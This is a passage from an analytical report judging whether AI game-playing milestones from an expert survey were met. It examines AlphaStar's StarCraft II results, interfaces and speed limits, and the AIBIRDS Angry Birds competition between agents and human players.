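If the milestone means beating professionals in general, there is a reasonable case that AlphaStar met it. In December 2018 it won all ten of its games against two professionals, and lost only the exhibition game that followed. The case depends on accepting one match-up, one map and an unrestricted view of the units. On the ladder, where conditions were tighter, the ratings suggest that a professional of TLO's level would have had a small edge over the Protoss agent and a large one over the Zerg agent.

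If "the best players" means the 200 players in a region's Grandmaster league, AlphaStar belonged to the group but did not dominate it. Its average position, within the top 0.15% of European players, corresponds to about 135th place. It would probably have won most games against the lower part of the league and lost most against the upper part.

If "the best players" means the champion and the few players who regularly compete for the title, nobody has shown that AlphaStar could win half its games against them. The ladder ratings suggest it couldn't, and the BlizzCon games were too few and too unequal to outweigh that evidence.

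The narrow reading fits the questionnaire best. Other game items in the survey use "professional game testers" or "novices" to set a lower standard, and the StarCraft item could have done the same. The Go item also describes the opponents as "the best", and few people would take that to include the hundredth-best professional. Because the wording is plural, though, a program needn't beat the world's top player in particular. Winning half its games against a handful of title contenders should be enough.

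Levermore gave up the broader reading after Alexander objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the absolute champions, and that he had seen no further progress since 2019. Alexander granted that a year of concerted effort might change this, but thought it speculative to assume it would.

Levermore quoted a two-thirds win rate for AlphaStar against Serral, which is above the 50% the milestone requires, so he must have given Serral's handicap a lot of weight. He was right to, since beating a champion who can't play normally doesn't count as beating one of the best players.

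Another reader replied that either verdict was reasonable. He argued that DeepMind had deliberately slowed AlphaStar down, and he saw no reason why a version without speed limits couldn't beat the best humans. A lab could also train a separate program to turn screen images into the data AlphaStar needed. On this view, the answer depends on whether respondents had a human-like speed limit in mind and how strictly one reads "feasible".

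The reply is a fair argument about feasibility, but it describes a program that nobody had built. On the narrow reading, what AlphaStar demonstrated still doesn't meet the clause.

### After AlphaStar

DeepMind did not go on to close the gap between AlphaStar and the best players. Scientific American reported that the lab considered its benchmark met and declared the StarCraft II challenge complete. David Silver, who co-led the project, indicated that the lab might stop there.

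Other researchers later built TStarBot-X, DI-star and ROA-Star, smaller-scale agents that also learned to play the full game. DeepMind's follow-up, AlphaStar Unplugged, tests how well agents can learn from recorded games alone. As of October 2026, none of them appears to have beaten a title contender in a fair series, meaning several games on varied maps, with the human on familiar equipment and free to adapt. This finding is provisional, because a small group's result against a professional could easily receive little attention.

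Language models have also played StarCraft II, but mostly against the game's built-in opponents, which are weak by this milestone's standard. AlphaStar's first imitation-trained agent already beat the "Elite" built-in opponent in 95% of games, and DeepMind judged that opponent to be about as good as a human in the gold league, several leagues below Grandmaster.

The evidence is more favorable on whether a top laboratory could meet the clause within a year. AlphaStar went from the top 0.5% of European players to the top 0.15% with 17 more days of training, and DeepMind chose to stop before progress had run out. But the last few hundred rating points may be the hardest, and confident forecasts about AlphaStar have failed before. After seeing the ladder results, Irpan still gave it about a 45% chance of being able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series by February 2020, provided that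 DeepMind kept working on it. The milestone is easier than that, and the best-resourced labs have had almost seven more years of better methods and hardware. So by mid-2026, a lab that wanted to could probably build a system that beats the best players half the time, at least with the kind of access to the game that AlphaStar had.

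## Judging StarCraft: speed of action and sight of the screen

The StarCraft item requires a program that wins when "given a video of the screen". Every version of AlphaStar received lists and numbers directly from the game's software instead of video, so on a strict reading it would fail this clause even if it had beaten every champion. The item has no clause about speed, but much of the dispute after the December 2018 matches was about how fast AlphaStar gave its commands.

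### What AlphaStar received and sent

A human player sees one part of the map in detail and a small overview of the rest. To look elsewhere, the player moves the view, which StarCraft players call the camera.

AlphaStar got its information through a raw interface or a camera interface, neither of which supplies pixels, the colored dots that make up a picture. The raw interface lists all visible units on the map, with each one's type, position, health and other properties. The camera interface gives full details only for units inside a movable window. DeepMind described the first two AlphaStar versions in this table, and Vinyals and colleagues described the third.

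| | December 2018 agents | January 2019 prototype | 2019 ladder agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Raw | Camera | Camera, with some features of the raw interface |
| Own units | Full list, whole map | On-screen information | Full list, whole map |
| Enemy units in sight | Full details, whole map | On-screen information | Full details inside the window; outside it, only owner, position and display status (such as a remembered building), not the kind of unit |
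| Where it could give orders | Anywhere | Inside the window | Anywhere for some orders; inside the window for others, such as placing a building |
| Screen pixels | None | None | None |

The December agents had the largest advantage. They could follow several parts of the map at once without using commands to look around. They also gave units orders directly, so they never had to drag a mouse around a group and couldn't select the wrong units. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game's research tools, had already called using the raw interface "cheating" in comparisons with humans, because it supplies so much extra information.

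The prototype that lost to MaNa in January played under conditions closer to a human's, but it received data about the units on its screen instead of a picture of them. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said it also received a list of what it had built.

The ladder agents' camera restricted them less than its name suggests. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), which describes a different StarCraft II program, called AlphaStar's camera "merely a movable rectangle" and objected that AlphaStar always saw all its own units. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals claimed that AlphaStar couldn't act outside its camera view, but according to his own paper, the agents could select units anywhere and send them to distant places. They seem to have rarely done this, probably because they had learned from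 human games.

The list also contained facts that a human has to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armor upgrades, the time before a unit can attack again, and the presence of units hidden behind others. The ladder agents' list included cloaked enemies inside the window, which human players see as a faint shimmer and often miss.

A looser reading of the clause would accept any data limited to what a player could have seen. The December agents fail that too, because nobody can see the whole map in detail at once. The ladder agents come close, and a lenient judge could pass them, but they still had a complete, constantly updated list of their own units, which is more than a screen shows.

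### Counting commands in the games against MaNa

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), the number of commands they issue in a minute. For the December matches, DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. The software dropped any commands above these limits. Vinyals said the values came from human statistics.

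After the matches, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had given fewer commands than either opponent. It attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the raw interface. Rick Korzekwa examined the recordings for AI Impacts in 2019 and disagreed.

| Measure, in APM | AlphaStar | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the December matches, from DeepMind | 277 | MaNa 390, TLO 678 |
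| Average in game 2 against MaNa, from Korzekwa | 180 | MaNa 270 |
| Busiest five seconds of game 2 | 495 | MaNa 615 |
| Five-second bursts in combat | Above 400 on 14 occasions and above 500 on six | Mostly 200 to 350 at their peaks |

By the first three rows, MaNa was faster than AlphaStar. But Korzekwa found that MaNa spent his busiest five seconds, early in game 2, flicking between two hotkeys, one for his workers and one for his main building, without giving either a new order. He may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar's busiest five seconds came near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It gave about 41 commands, most of them for the fight. It moved units out of vulnerable positions, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies and lifted others off the ground to disable them.

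Korzekwa therefore needed to know how fast people play while fighting. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 recordings of tournament games with at least one of them. He set aside files that no longer opened and games that repeated players, race match-ups or maps, and stopped at 15, which seemed enough. He divided each game into five-second bins, took each player's three highest peaks, and noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He added two to four more bins of combat for each player. He also examined about ten peaks from each of AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

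The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. Some also had high figures in combat, but those bursts seemed to include repeated clicks or orders to produce new units. Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM from fighting alone. One professional won a game with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's lowest five-second peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500.

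He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that it probably won through speed. He also listed several weaknesses in his method:

- The Reddit users may have overlooked faster players.
- He decided by eye whether a player was fighting, and he is not an expert on the game.
- The software he used could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when each bin lasts only five.
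- The choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary.
- The software left out some actions, including camera movements, and he hadn't studied its code closely.

These problems make the upper end of the human range uncertain, but they probably don't account for the gap between 350 and 500. It is harder to establish that speed decided the match. The recordings can't show whether a slower AlphaStar would have lost, and the agents also had the raw interface, so they didn't need to look around the map.

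### Why averages mislead

A high human average includes many commands that do nothing. DeepMind clarified five days after announcing the results that TLO's 678 came partly from rapid-fire hotkeys. Korzekwa found that Serral once gave 100 commands in ten seconds, but about a third of them came from holding down a key to turn many units into another type. Korzekwa also played two games against the built-in opponent, one normally and one with as many pointless commands as he could give. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, but he played about equally well.

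An average also doesn't show when a player gave the commands. Adding 20 well-aimed commands to one decisive fight in a ten-minute game raises the average by only 2 APM. AlphaStar seems to have used few commands in quiet periods and many in battle, so it could have had a very large advantage there despite its low average. DeepMind conceded in a clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

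The average reaction time DeepMind gave, 350 milliseconds, has the same weakness. AlphaStar chose how long to wait before it next looked at the game, so it could take long pauses while nothing was happening and look more often during a fight.

### The tighter cap for the ladder

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind lowered AlphaStar's action limit before it played anonymously on the European ladder. The old limit was 50 actions in five seconds. The new one was 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that limits also applied over longer periods, but he didn't give their values.

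There is no accepted standard of fairness for real-time games between people and computers, so DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard staff. TLO approved the result. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He was well placed to compare the two versions because he had played against both, but he was also a member of the team and an author of the paper.

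The cap looks realistic because 264 falls near the middle of Korzekwa's range for professionals in combat, but the two figures count actions differently. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes how one action in the raw interface can combine three ordinary ones: selecting units, choosing what they should do, and choosing a target. At most, a person would need 66 actions to match 22 of AlphaStar's. Usually the difference is smaller, because a player's units are often already selected. The cap also ignored repeated commands, and the game's own counter weights some actions more heavily. These differences may explain why Korzekwa saw peaks of up to 380 APM, all outside combat, in games that players believed were AlphaStar's.

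The cap doesn't cover precision. AlphaStar sent units to points on a 256 by 256 grid, which was coarser than a human's mouse within the camera view. Vinyals put its accuracy at about half the width of a mid-sized unit. But when it attacked a particular unit, it picked that unit from the list, so it couldn't misclick in a crowded battle as a human easily can.

The typical delay before the ladder version of AlphaStar reacted to a surprise was probably 300 milliseconds or more. The headline figure of about 110 milliseconds, which would be very fast for a person, covers only the time between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar also waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, and a surprise could come at any point in that wait.

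Lower limits may have improved the way AlphaStar played. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier agents often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, but that their strategies soon became more varied under the new restrictions. Vinyals and colleagues found something similar in small experiments. Agents trained with a much lower limit were weaker, but so were agents trained with a higher one. The researchers suggested that the faster agents spent their training refining small maneuvers instead of learning different strategies. These experiments used one map, one match-up and much less training, so they don't show that a fast agent would still be weaker after a full training run.

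### Does superhuman speed count against a program?

One view is that AlphaStar's speed made its victories uninformative. We already knew that computers can do simple things faster than people, and Korzekwa argued that we should care more about whether they make better decisions. In one December game, AlphaStar used Stalkers to defeat an army built around Immortals, which usually beat Stalkers, by attacking from several directions and controlling each group very precisely. The game's designers balanced these units for human players, so a program that can control them much better in a sense has a stronger army.

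A former semi-professional player, who had reached Grandmaster and co-written a paper on predicting StarCraft II results, thought this was a misunderstanding of the game. He argued that a player's skill consists of working out the right actions very quickly. People can physically press keys as fast as AlphaStar gave commands, as MaNa's hotkey switching shows, but they play more slowly in battle because they need time to decide what to do. A grandmaster would lose to a chess program at speed chess for the same reason, and people would not attribute the loss to slow hands. He expected a program with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control to make largely the same "inhuman" moves.

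This is a good argument about decisions, but MaNa's hotkeys are weak evidence for its physical part, because switching between two keys needs no aim. Selecting one damaged unit in a moving crowd and sending it to safety requires careful aim, which slows people down. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking professionals to click on a known sequence of small moving targets, with nothing to decide. If they can't keep up 500 APM, at least part of AlphaStar's advantage was mechanical.

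Both sides are mainly arguing about what AlphaStar's wins reveal about intelligence. The milestone is narrower, and its wording favors a third position, that a program with no speed limit would count. It specifies whom the program must beat, how often, and what input it receives, but doesn't mention speed or require a mouse and keyboard. Other items in the survey do include conditions on training time, so a strict judge has no basis for adding a condition here.

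Any argument for limiting the program to human speed has to rely on what respondents pictured. Because the item's note mentions long-term planning, a respondent may have imagined a program that outplans its opponent, and might feel cheated by one that wins with perfect control of a single type of unit. But the note describes the game without specifying how the program has to win. It also lists continuous play and a huge range of possible actions, and fast control helps with both.

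The video clause would also limit speed indirectly. A program that saw only the screen would have to move the camera to see what was happening elsewhere, and it could not pick units from a list. It might still click faster than any person, but it would lose some of the advantages that made AlphaStar's bursts effective.

On a strict reading, therefore, speed isn't a reason to fail AlphaStar. But AlphaStar still falls short if speed is ignored, because the two professionals its fast December agents beat weren't among the very best, and those agents used the raw interface. A judge who requires human speed has to rely on the ladder agents, whose ratings suggest they would have lost most games against title contenders.

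### Would video be a routine addition?

In early 2019, Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group when they expected to see a public agent that was "very clearly better than the best humans" while using only screen pixels and playing at human speed. He got 20 usable answers. The median was two years, or early 2021, and the average weighted by self-rated expertise was slightly under four years. The poll was informal. Five respondents had ties to AI Impacts, and respondents on average rated their knowledge of both StarCraft and AI a little below 5 out of 10. They were also forecasting something harder than the milestone, which sets no speed limit and requires only an even record. No such agent seems to have appeared within either period.

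Korzekwa noted at the time that the survey's StarCraft forecast had not resolved because of the video clause. People who knew more about machine learning had given him the impression that playing from pixels was "not out of reach". DeepMind's programs had already learned Atari games from screen images, and some people inferred that the same methods would work for StarCraft if a lab spent more on computing. Vinyals said in January 2019 that DeepMind had no current plans to train an agent on pixels with a mouse and keyboard, so the absence of a result is partly due to a lack of effort.

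The easiest approach would probably be to use a separate program that turns each video frame into a list of units, as one of Levermore's readers suggested. Because "given" limits only what a program receives during a match, a lab could train the frame-reading program on any data. Good training examples would be easy to produce, since the game's software can supply both a picture and the correct data for the same moment. The strategic part of the system could then learn from the lists, so the lab would not have to render detailed images for thousands of simultaneous games. The 2021 study of a different agent gave rendering time as one of its reasons for using simplified map layers.

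Connecting such a translator to AlphaStar would still take real work. StarCraft's units overlap in battle, and their health bars are small. Misjudging one unit's health is usually harmless, but overlooking a cloaked unit, which is almost invisible, can lose a game. The system would also have to remember everything outside the current view. The ladder agents never had to do this for their own units, so a lab would have to retrain them with less information.

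The January prototype suggests that this loss of information is manageable. On an internal leaderboard, DeepMind rated it almost as strong as an agent with the raw interface, though MaNa beat it. In later tests, Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera interface made imitation-trained agents somewhat worse against a built-in opponent. Neither experiment included errors in reading the screen. Extending the system to video is plausible, but DeepMind didn't test this, so we don't know whether it would be routine.

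### StarCraft and other games from the screen

*AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced 21 StarCraft II scenarios that give programs color images along with written descriptions and structured data. Programs trained by reinforcement learning won at most 19.3% of the time after five million training steps. General vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text, won 75–90% of the time without any training on the scenarios. This shows that such models can make sensible choices in parts of the game. It doesn't satisfy the clause, because the scenarios aren't full matches against leading professionals and the images come with other information.

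No program appears to have beaten title contenders with any kind of input, so most of the evidence about how hard the video clause is to meet comes from other games.

Agents with almost exactly the right access now exist. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for three-dimensional games that receives 720p video and no hidden game data. It responds through 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements. These controls are stricter than the survey's item, which leaves the form of the commands open.

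The main difficulty for large general models is time. *GameWorld* (2026), a test of agents on browser games, notes that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard is highly sensitive to the model's delay. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this delay on 120 browser games. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model that can read images, chose one action per response. It succeeded in 56.1% of attempts when the game paused for it to think and in 38.3% when the game kept running. Its median response took 6.1 seconds, enough time for a StarCraft professional in combat to give roughly 20 to 36 commands.

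Zhao and colleagues then let the model write short programs that read the screen and kept playing without the model. One program, for a shooting game, found the player's ship by its blue pixels and dodged nearby bullets while firing. Success with the clock running rose to 68.6%, and in the games where doing nothing leads to failure, it rose from 16.7% to 62.5%. These programs took about 0.4 seconds per step, or 150 steps a minute, which is below the usual combat speed of a StarCraft professional.

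Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, reached a similar result on GameWorld's 170 tasks. A model wrote a program, watched recordings of its attempts and revised it, with at most eight attempts of one minute each. The best version got 47.8% of the way through a task on average, compared with 30.9% for a small model trained to play directly from the screen. The programs could act five times a second and had to work out the game's state from pixels on their own.

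These results make playing from video look much more ordinary than it did in 2016, but they come from small games in which the agent only has to complete a task. Finding a blue ship is far easier than tracking two armies. However, the delay of a large general model is weak evidence of how fast a specialized StarCraft agent would be. AlphaStar needed only about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act. A lab could train a fast network for the game instead of using a general model to choose each move.

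A match that Elon Musk proposed in November 2025 would be a much closer test. His company xAI would pit its Grok 5 model against T1, the world champions at League of Legends, a fast team game with hidden enemies. Grok would watch a monitor through a camera and could react and click no faster than a professional. T1 accepted, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported in April 2026 that the match had no confirmed date. A win under those rules would be strong evidence that playing from video is no longer a serious obstacle in complex games.

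On the demonstrated test, AlphaStar does not meet the video clause, and no other StarCraft program is known to have met it at anything near champion level. Feasibility is harder to judge. By mid-2026, a top laboratory could probably have built a good translator from video to game data within a year, because it could easily generate training examples. In the same year, it would also have to produce a player stronger than AlphaStar that could cope with a narrower view and occasional errors in the translated data. Each part is likely to succeed on its own, but the chance of achieving both in one year is lower, perhaps slightly better than even.

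## Judging Angry Birds: the competition against human players

The Angry Birds milestone requires a program that can "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players", and no program seems to have come close. In the best-documented match, in 2017, 44 of 45 people at an AI conference outscored all four of the strongest programs. The surveyed researchers were more confident about this milestone than about any of the other five game items, giving it a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2022. Angry Birds looks much easier than StarCraft because it has no opponent, nothing moves until the player shoots, and young children can play it.

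### The game and the competition

Each level has a slingshot, a few birds, and some green pigs in or around structures of wood, ice and stone. The player fires the birds one at a time in a fixed order and solves the level by destroying every pig. The birds have different strengths. For example, yellow birds go through wood particularly well, and blue birds can split into three in flight. A solved level earns points for the damage done and for each unused bird.

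AIBIRDS is a competition for programs, called agents, that play Angry Birds. In *Angry Birds AI Challenge* (Renz, 2012), Jochen Renz of the Australian National University announced the first competition, in Sydney in December 2012. *AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015) gives the goal as building an agent that plays as well as the best human players or better. The survey's note on this item mentions the competition, so the competition's results are the obvious evidence to check.

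An agent takes a shot in five steps:

1. It requests a screenshot from the server, which runs the game in a web browser.
2. Vision software turns the picture into a list of objects, with the type and approximate outline of each. The organizers supply this software, though some teams write their own.
3. The agent picks a target, and a second supplied program calculates where to release the bird to hit it on a high or low arc.
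4. The agent sends the release point and the moment at which to trigger the bird's special ability.
5. It waits for the blocks to stop moving and requests a new screenshot.

The agent starts from the same picture as a human player, so this item avoids the dispute about AlphaStar's interface.

*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules. In each knock-out round, agents have 30 minutes to play eight levels. They can replay levels in any order, and only their best score on each level counts. An unsolved level earns nothing, however much damage the agent did.

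No team sees the levels beforehand, but the levels contain only objects the organizers have announced, so "new levels" means new arrangements of familiar objects. A strict judge might also want unfamiliar objects or different physics, but the agents have not yet beaten people at the easier version.

The man-versus-machine challenge comes last, after the agents' grand final. Each human volunteer may enter once and has ten minutes to play four new levels. The four semi-finalist agents then play the same levels with the same time limit.

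### Results against people

The 2012 scores in this table come from The Leader's newspaper report *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine*. Stephenson and colleagues give the results for the other years, mostly as rankings rather than scores.

| Year | Best human score | Best agent score | Where the best agent stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 565,000 | 530,000 | Behind the human winner |
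| 2013 | Not given | Not given | Behind half of the human players |
| 2014 | Not given | Not given | Behind a third |
| 2015 | Not given | Not given | Among the top eighth |
| 2016 | Not given | Not given | Among the top eighth |
| 2017 | 178,290 | 73,540 | Behind 44 of 45 |

Between 2013 and 2015, the best agent rose from the middle of the human field to its top eighth. A researcher who knew this when answering the survey in spring 2016 had good reason to expect a win within a few years.

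The organizers made the 2017 levels much harder, so that year's collapse doesn't mean the agents had become worse. The organizers thought the agents had kept improving on traditionally designed levels.

Later reports also suggest that people still played better than the agents, but they give no scores for the human match. In 2018, the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* described the coming challenge against people as "even tougher" than the agents' final, which Bamberg's agent, BamBirds, had just lost. The organizers were more hopeful in July 2019, when Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019) asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI might surpass human performance that year. BamBirds won the agents' contest in 2019, but the university wrote in *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* that beating human champions would "still take some time".

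*Angry AI Birds*, a December 2022 blog post, reproduces what appears to be the organizers' own assessment, which rates the best agents as reasonable players but none of them as close to good human players. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) were harsher, writing in *AI Birds* that agents had not even beaten average human players. Wolter and Haase belong to the Bamberg group that built BamBirds, so they had no obvious motive to play down the agents' results. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the 2015 and 2016 results, when the best agent beat most of the visitors, but it fits the 2017 results, which came from harder levels.

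It is unclear whether the competition still runs. BamBirds lost the 2021 final to Agent X, an improved version of BamBirds' published code, and the University of Bamberg looked forward to another contest in 2022 in *BamBirds are vice champions*. As of October 2026, there seems to be no report of a human match since then. A newer contest, LLMs4PCG, used a copy of the game in 2025, but its language models design levels rather than play them.

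### The 2017 match in detail

The human winner was Sebastian Rudolph, a researcher from Dresden.

| Player | Levels solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Rudolph | Not reported | 178,290 |
| PlanA+ | 3 of 4 | 73,540 |
| IHSEV | 3 of 4 | 71,020 |
| Eagle's Wing | 2 of 4 | 43,830 |
| Angry-HEX | 1 of 4 | 22,920 |

The unsolved levels account for only part of the gap. PlanA+ averaged about 24,500 points per solved level. A fourth level at that rate would have raised its total to 98,000, a little over half of Rudolph's. This comparison is rough because some levels offer more points than others, but Rudolph probably also solved levels with more birds left over or more damage done than PlanA+ did.

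The agents' rankings changed a great deal from one set of levels to the next. Eagle's Wing won the main competition that year but came third of the four agents against people, while PlanA+ went from fourth to first. Datalab, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, had the highest score in the qualifying round, 483,750, but scored only 97,100 in the quarter-final and was eliminated. A narrow win by an agent on four levels would therefore be weak evidence that it was the better player, but the human lead in 2017 was far too large for that doubt to matter.

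A fairer objection is that the organizers chose levels that exposed the agents' weaknesses. Several levels that year required a first shot that wasn't obvious, and Stephenson and colleagues recommended that future contests include levels that are hard for agents and easy for people. An agent could lose a match on levels like these and still be better than people on an ordinary new level.

The survey item doesn't specify how to choose the levels. On a loose reading, ordinary levels are enough, so the 2015 and 2016 competitions are the better test. The best agent did well in those years, but some conference visitors still beat it.

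### Were these the best human players?

The human opponents were not the best Angry Birds players. Renz described them as "typically conference participants". The 2012 winner, Dengji Zhao, was playing the game for the first time. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* jokingly credited Rudolph with saving "the honour of mankind", but he too was just a conference attendee who had entered.

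Practice makes a clear difference in this game. For *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (Nikonova and Gemrot, 2019), four volunteers replayed 21 of the game's original levels until each thought they could not improve. The most experienced, who played almost every day, scored 1,191,660 points. The least experienced, who had played only a couple of times long before, scored 983,840. Four people are only enough for an illustration, but the gap suggests that a dedicated player would beat most conference visitors.

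An agent that loses to visitors in the competition has certainly not beaten the best players, but one that comes first among them might not have either. A judge would still need a match against people with an established record on unfamiliar levels. Angry Birds has no well-known equivalent of StarCraft's Grandmaster league, so finding those people would take some work. The 2019 survey's wording avoided this problem by naming the man-versus-machine challenge, which set an easier test.

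### Why a simple game is hard for a program

A chess program can calculate exactly what position each move will produce, so it can examine millions of continuations before choosing. An Angry Birds agent can't do this reliably, because it isn't given each block's mass, friction or precise position.

An agent can test shots in its own simulation of the level, but small errors can make the simulation mispredict the result. Angry Birds uses Box2D, a freely available physics engine, so the basic laws are known. The agent still has to estimate the parameters from what it observes and read each object's position from a small picture. A slight error may decide whether a falling block hits the next one, after which the simulated collapse quickly diverges from the real one. Renz told The Leader that changing a shot by "ten thousandths of a degree" can produce a completely different result.

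The number of possible shots is also enormous, because the release point and the moment of triggering a special ability can both vary almost continuously. A slight change can turn a useless shot into a good one. Nikonova and Gemrot often saw their agent earn a few points at 49 degrees and then finish the same level with a new high score at 50.

An agent has little chance to learn by trial and error. Playing a level can take two or three minutes, because the birds have to fly and the structure has to settle each time. According to Wolter and colleagues, finalists typically get 20 minutes for eight levels, enough for about two to five attempts at each. The human match allows the same average time per level, with ten minutes for four levels.

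Some levels also require planning several shots ahead. Wolter and colleagues describe a level in which the player gets a blue bird and then a yellow one. The yellow bird can break through two wooden pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one pillar, which brings down stones and makes the level impossible. The player therefore has to waste the blue bird by firing it over the structure. A person can foresee this, but BamBirds has to fail the level once before it tries something else.

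### The main designs and their limits

Most successful agents have used strategies written by people. Datalab, which won in 2014 and 2015, had four: hit as many pigs as possible, bring down a building, set off dynamite, or use round blocks that can roll. It estimated the value of each strategy and chose the one with the highest value. Eagle's Wing chose among five similar strategies, but learned how to value them from a small set of practice levels.

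These agents are fast, and each of their strategies captures something people know about the game. They fail when a level needs a strategy that nobody programmed. They also tend to choose the shot that looks best for the current bird without considering the next one. In a 2017 quarter-final level, the player had to destroy some wooden supports so that stone blocks would fall and expose a pig. Stephenson and colleagues thought people would easily see this, but none of the agents solved the level.

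BamBirds relies on qualitative physical reasoning, which describes a scene through relations such as "above" and "supports" rather than exact forces. If a block of ice supports a stone and the stone is above a pig, the agent has a rule for shooting the ice. It gives each candidate shot a confidence score and remembers what it has tried. BamBirds had won the competition three times when Wolter and colleagues described it.

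In a test on 131 competition levels, with five minutes for each, the agent left 32 unsolved. A version that considered risky "last resort" shots from the start, instead of only when it had no other options, left 36 unsolved. A difference of four levels could easily be luck. The more informative result is that one of the best agents failed on about a quarter of the levels, even with twice as much time per level as in a typical final.

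Qualitative rules don't specify the angle or force of a shot, so the agent may choose the right block to hit but get either one wrong. When the shot fails, the agent can't easily determine whether the plan was bad or only the aim.

IHSEV, from a French engineering school in Brest, took the opposite approach and tried out many shots in its own Box2D simulation. This can find solutions that no strategy writer thought of, but the simulation never quite matches the game. In the 2016 competition, IHSEV beat BamBirds by 470,940 to 280,390 in the quarter-final and by 562,820 to 406,200 in the semi-final, then lost the final by 288,720 to 451,250. Wolter and colleagues attributed the reversal to the growing complexity of the levels, which makes simulation errors matter more. IHSEV also had the best score in the 2017 quarter-final and semi-final before losing the final to Eagle's Wing. Two finals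 are limited evidence for this explanation, and slow calculation may also have hurt IHSEV, since a slower agent gets fewer attempts.

### Learning agents and levels they had not seen

Deep reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaStar, has done poorly in this competition. The clearest example is AngryBNU, which Beijing Normal University entered in 2017. It scored 1,382,540 points on 42 original levels that every team could practise on, but zero on the competition's new levels in both rounds it played. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that it had probably fitted the practice levels too closely.

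Practice scores on known levels are weak evidence of the physical reasoning that new levels require. The organizers give every team a "naive" agent that shoots at a randomly chosen pig, and it scored 1,439,660 on the same 42 levels, beating six of the ten agents entered in 2017, including AngryBNU, IHSEV and BamBirds. Repeatedly shooting directly at pigs evidently works well in the original game when agents have two hours for each set of 21 levels.

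Nikonova and Gemrot's DQ-Birds went further than AngryBNU. It adapted the deep Q-network, DeepMind's Atari program, which estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. DQ-Birds shrank the picture of the level to 84 by 84 pixels, estimated the value of 91 shots, one for each whole degree from 0 to 90, and fired at the angle with the highest estimate.

At first, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a shot that scored above 3,000 and −1 otherwise, so a shot worth 70,000 points earned the same reward as one worth 3,001. To make the reward reflect how good a shot was, they replaced it with the score divided by the highest score that any human or agent had reached on that level.

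DQ-Birds scored 1,007,189 points on the 21 levels it had trained on, more than the least experienced of the four volunteers but 15% less than the daily player. The people had unlimited attempts while the agent had one per level, but the agent had the advantage of having already practised on these levels.

Nikonova and Gemrot also tested DQ-Birds on ten levels it had never seen, with no new kinds of bird, and it failed to complete most of them. These levels were harder than the training ones, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. In the quarter-final of the 2018 competition, DQ-Birds solved three of eight new levels and came sixth of nine with 185,869 points, while the winner had 405,260. Nikonova and Gemrot reported that this was the best result by any neural-network agent up to then.

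DQ-Birds trained on about 115,000 screenshots from only 21 levels. The competition's version of the game runs in real time, and the agent waited five seconds for the blocks to settle before each screenshot, so the waiting alone would take about 160 hours on one copy of the game. That is a lot for a small team but very little for a laboratory like DeepMind, which ran thousands of games at once to train AlphaStar.

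### Did the milestone fail only because nobody tried?

Among the game items, Angry Birds is the best candidate for a task that was feasible but that no top laboratory bothered to do. When a reader asked Levermore why experts thought the game would be so hard, he replied that they had expected it to be relatively easy. He said the surprise was that nobody had done it, which he thought was "mostly explained by no labs seriously trying it".

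The teams that did compete had modest resources, which supports his view. They had five weeks to prepare for the 2012 contest. BamBirds grew largely out of student projects and theses. When AngryBNU needed more memory than usual in 2017, the organizers increased the memory of each agent's computer from 4 to 8 gigabytes, about as much as an ordinary laptop had. Wolter and colleagues report that teams with learning-based agents did badly and then stopped entering. Ten years of results from such groups show that the problem is hard to solve with modest effort, but the survey asked what one of the best-resourced labs could do within a year.

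Levermore's own numbers fit his explanation less well. His 40–50% guess that top labs could have achieved two of four unmet milestones, including Angry Birds, implies about a 33–39% chance for each if the four were equally likely and independent. Angry Birds may well be easier than the other three, but its chance would have to be much higher for lack of effort to be the main explanation. The experts had given it a 90% chance by about the same date. Levermore's guess was rough, so the mismatch is better treated as a sign of his uncertainty than as a refutation.

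People close to the competition doubted that more effort alone would be enough. Stephenson and colleagues called the survey's forecast of about three years "a severe underestimation" of the difficulty. Wolter and colleagues were also pessimistic about the near future and argued that the parts of an agent need to interact much more flexibly. Both groups know the game far better than most survey respondents did, but their experience came from small projects and agents that could hardly practise. Insiders had also been too optimistic about AI, as when Renz said after the first contest that it was "probably the last chance for humans to win".

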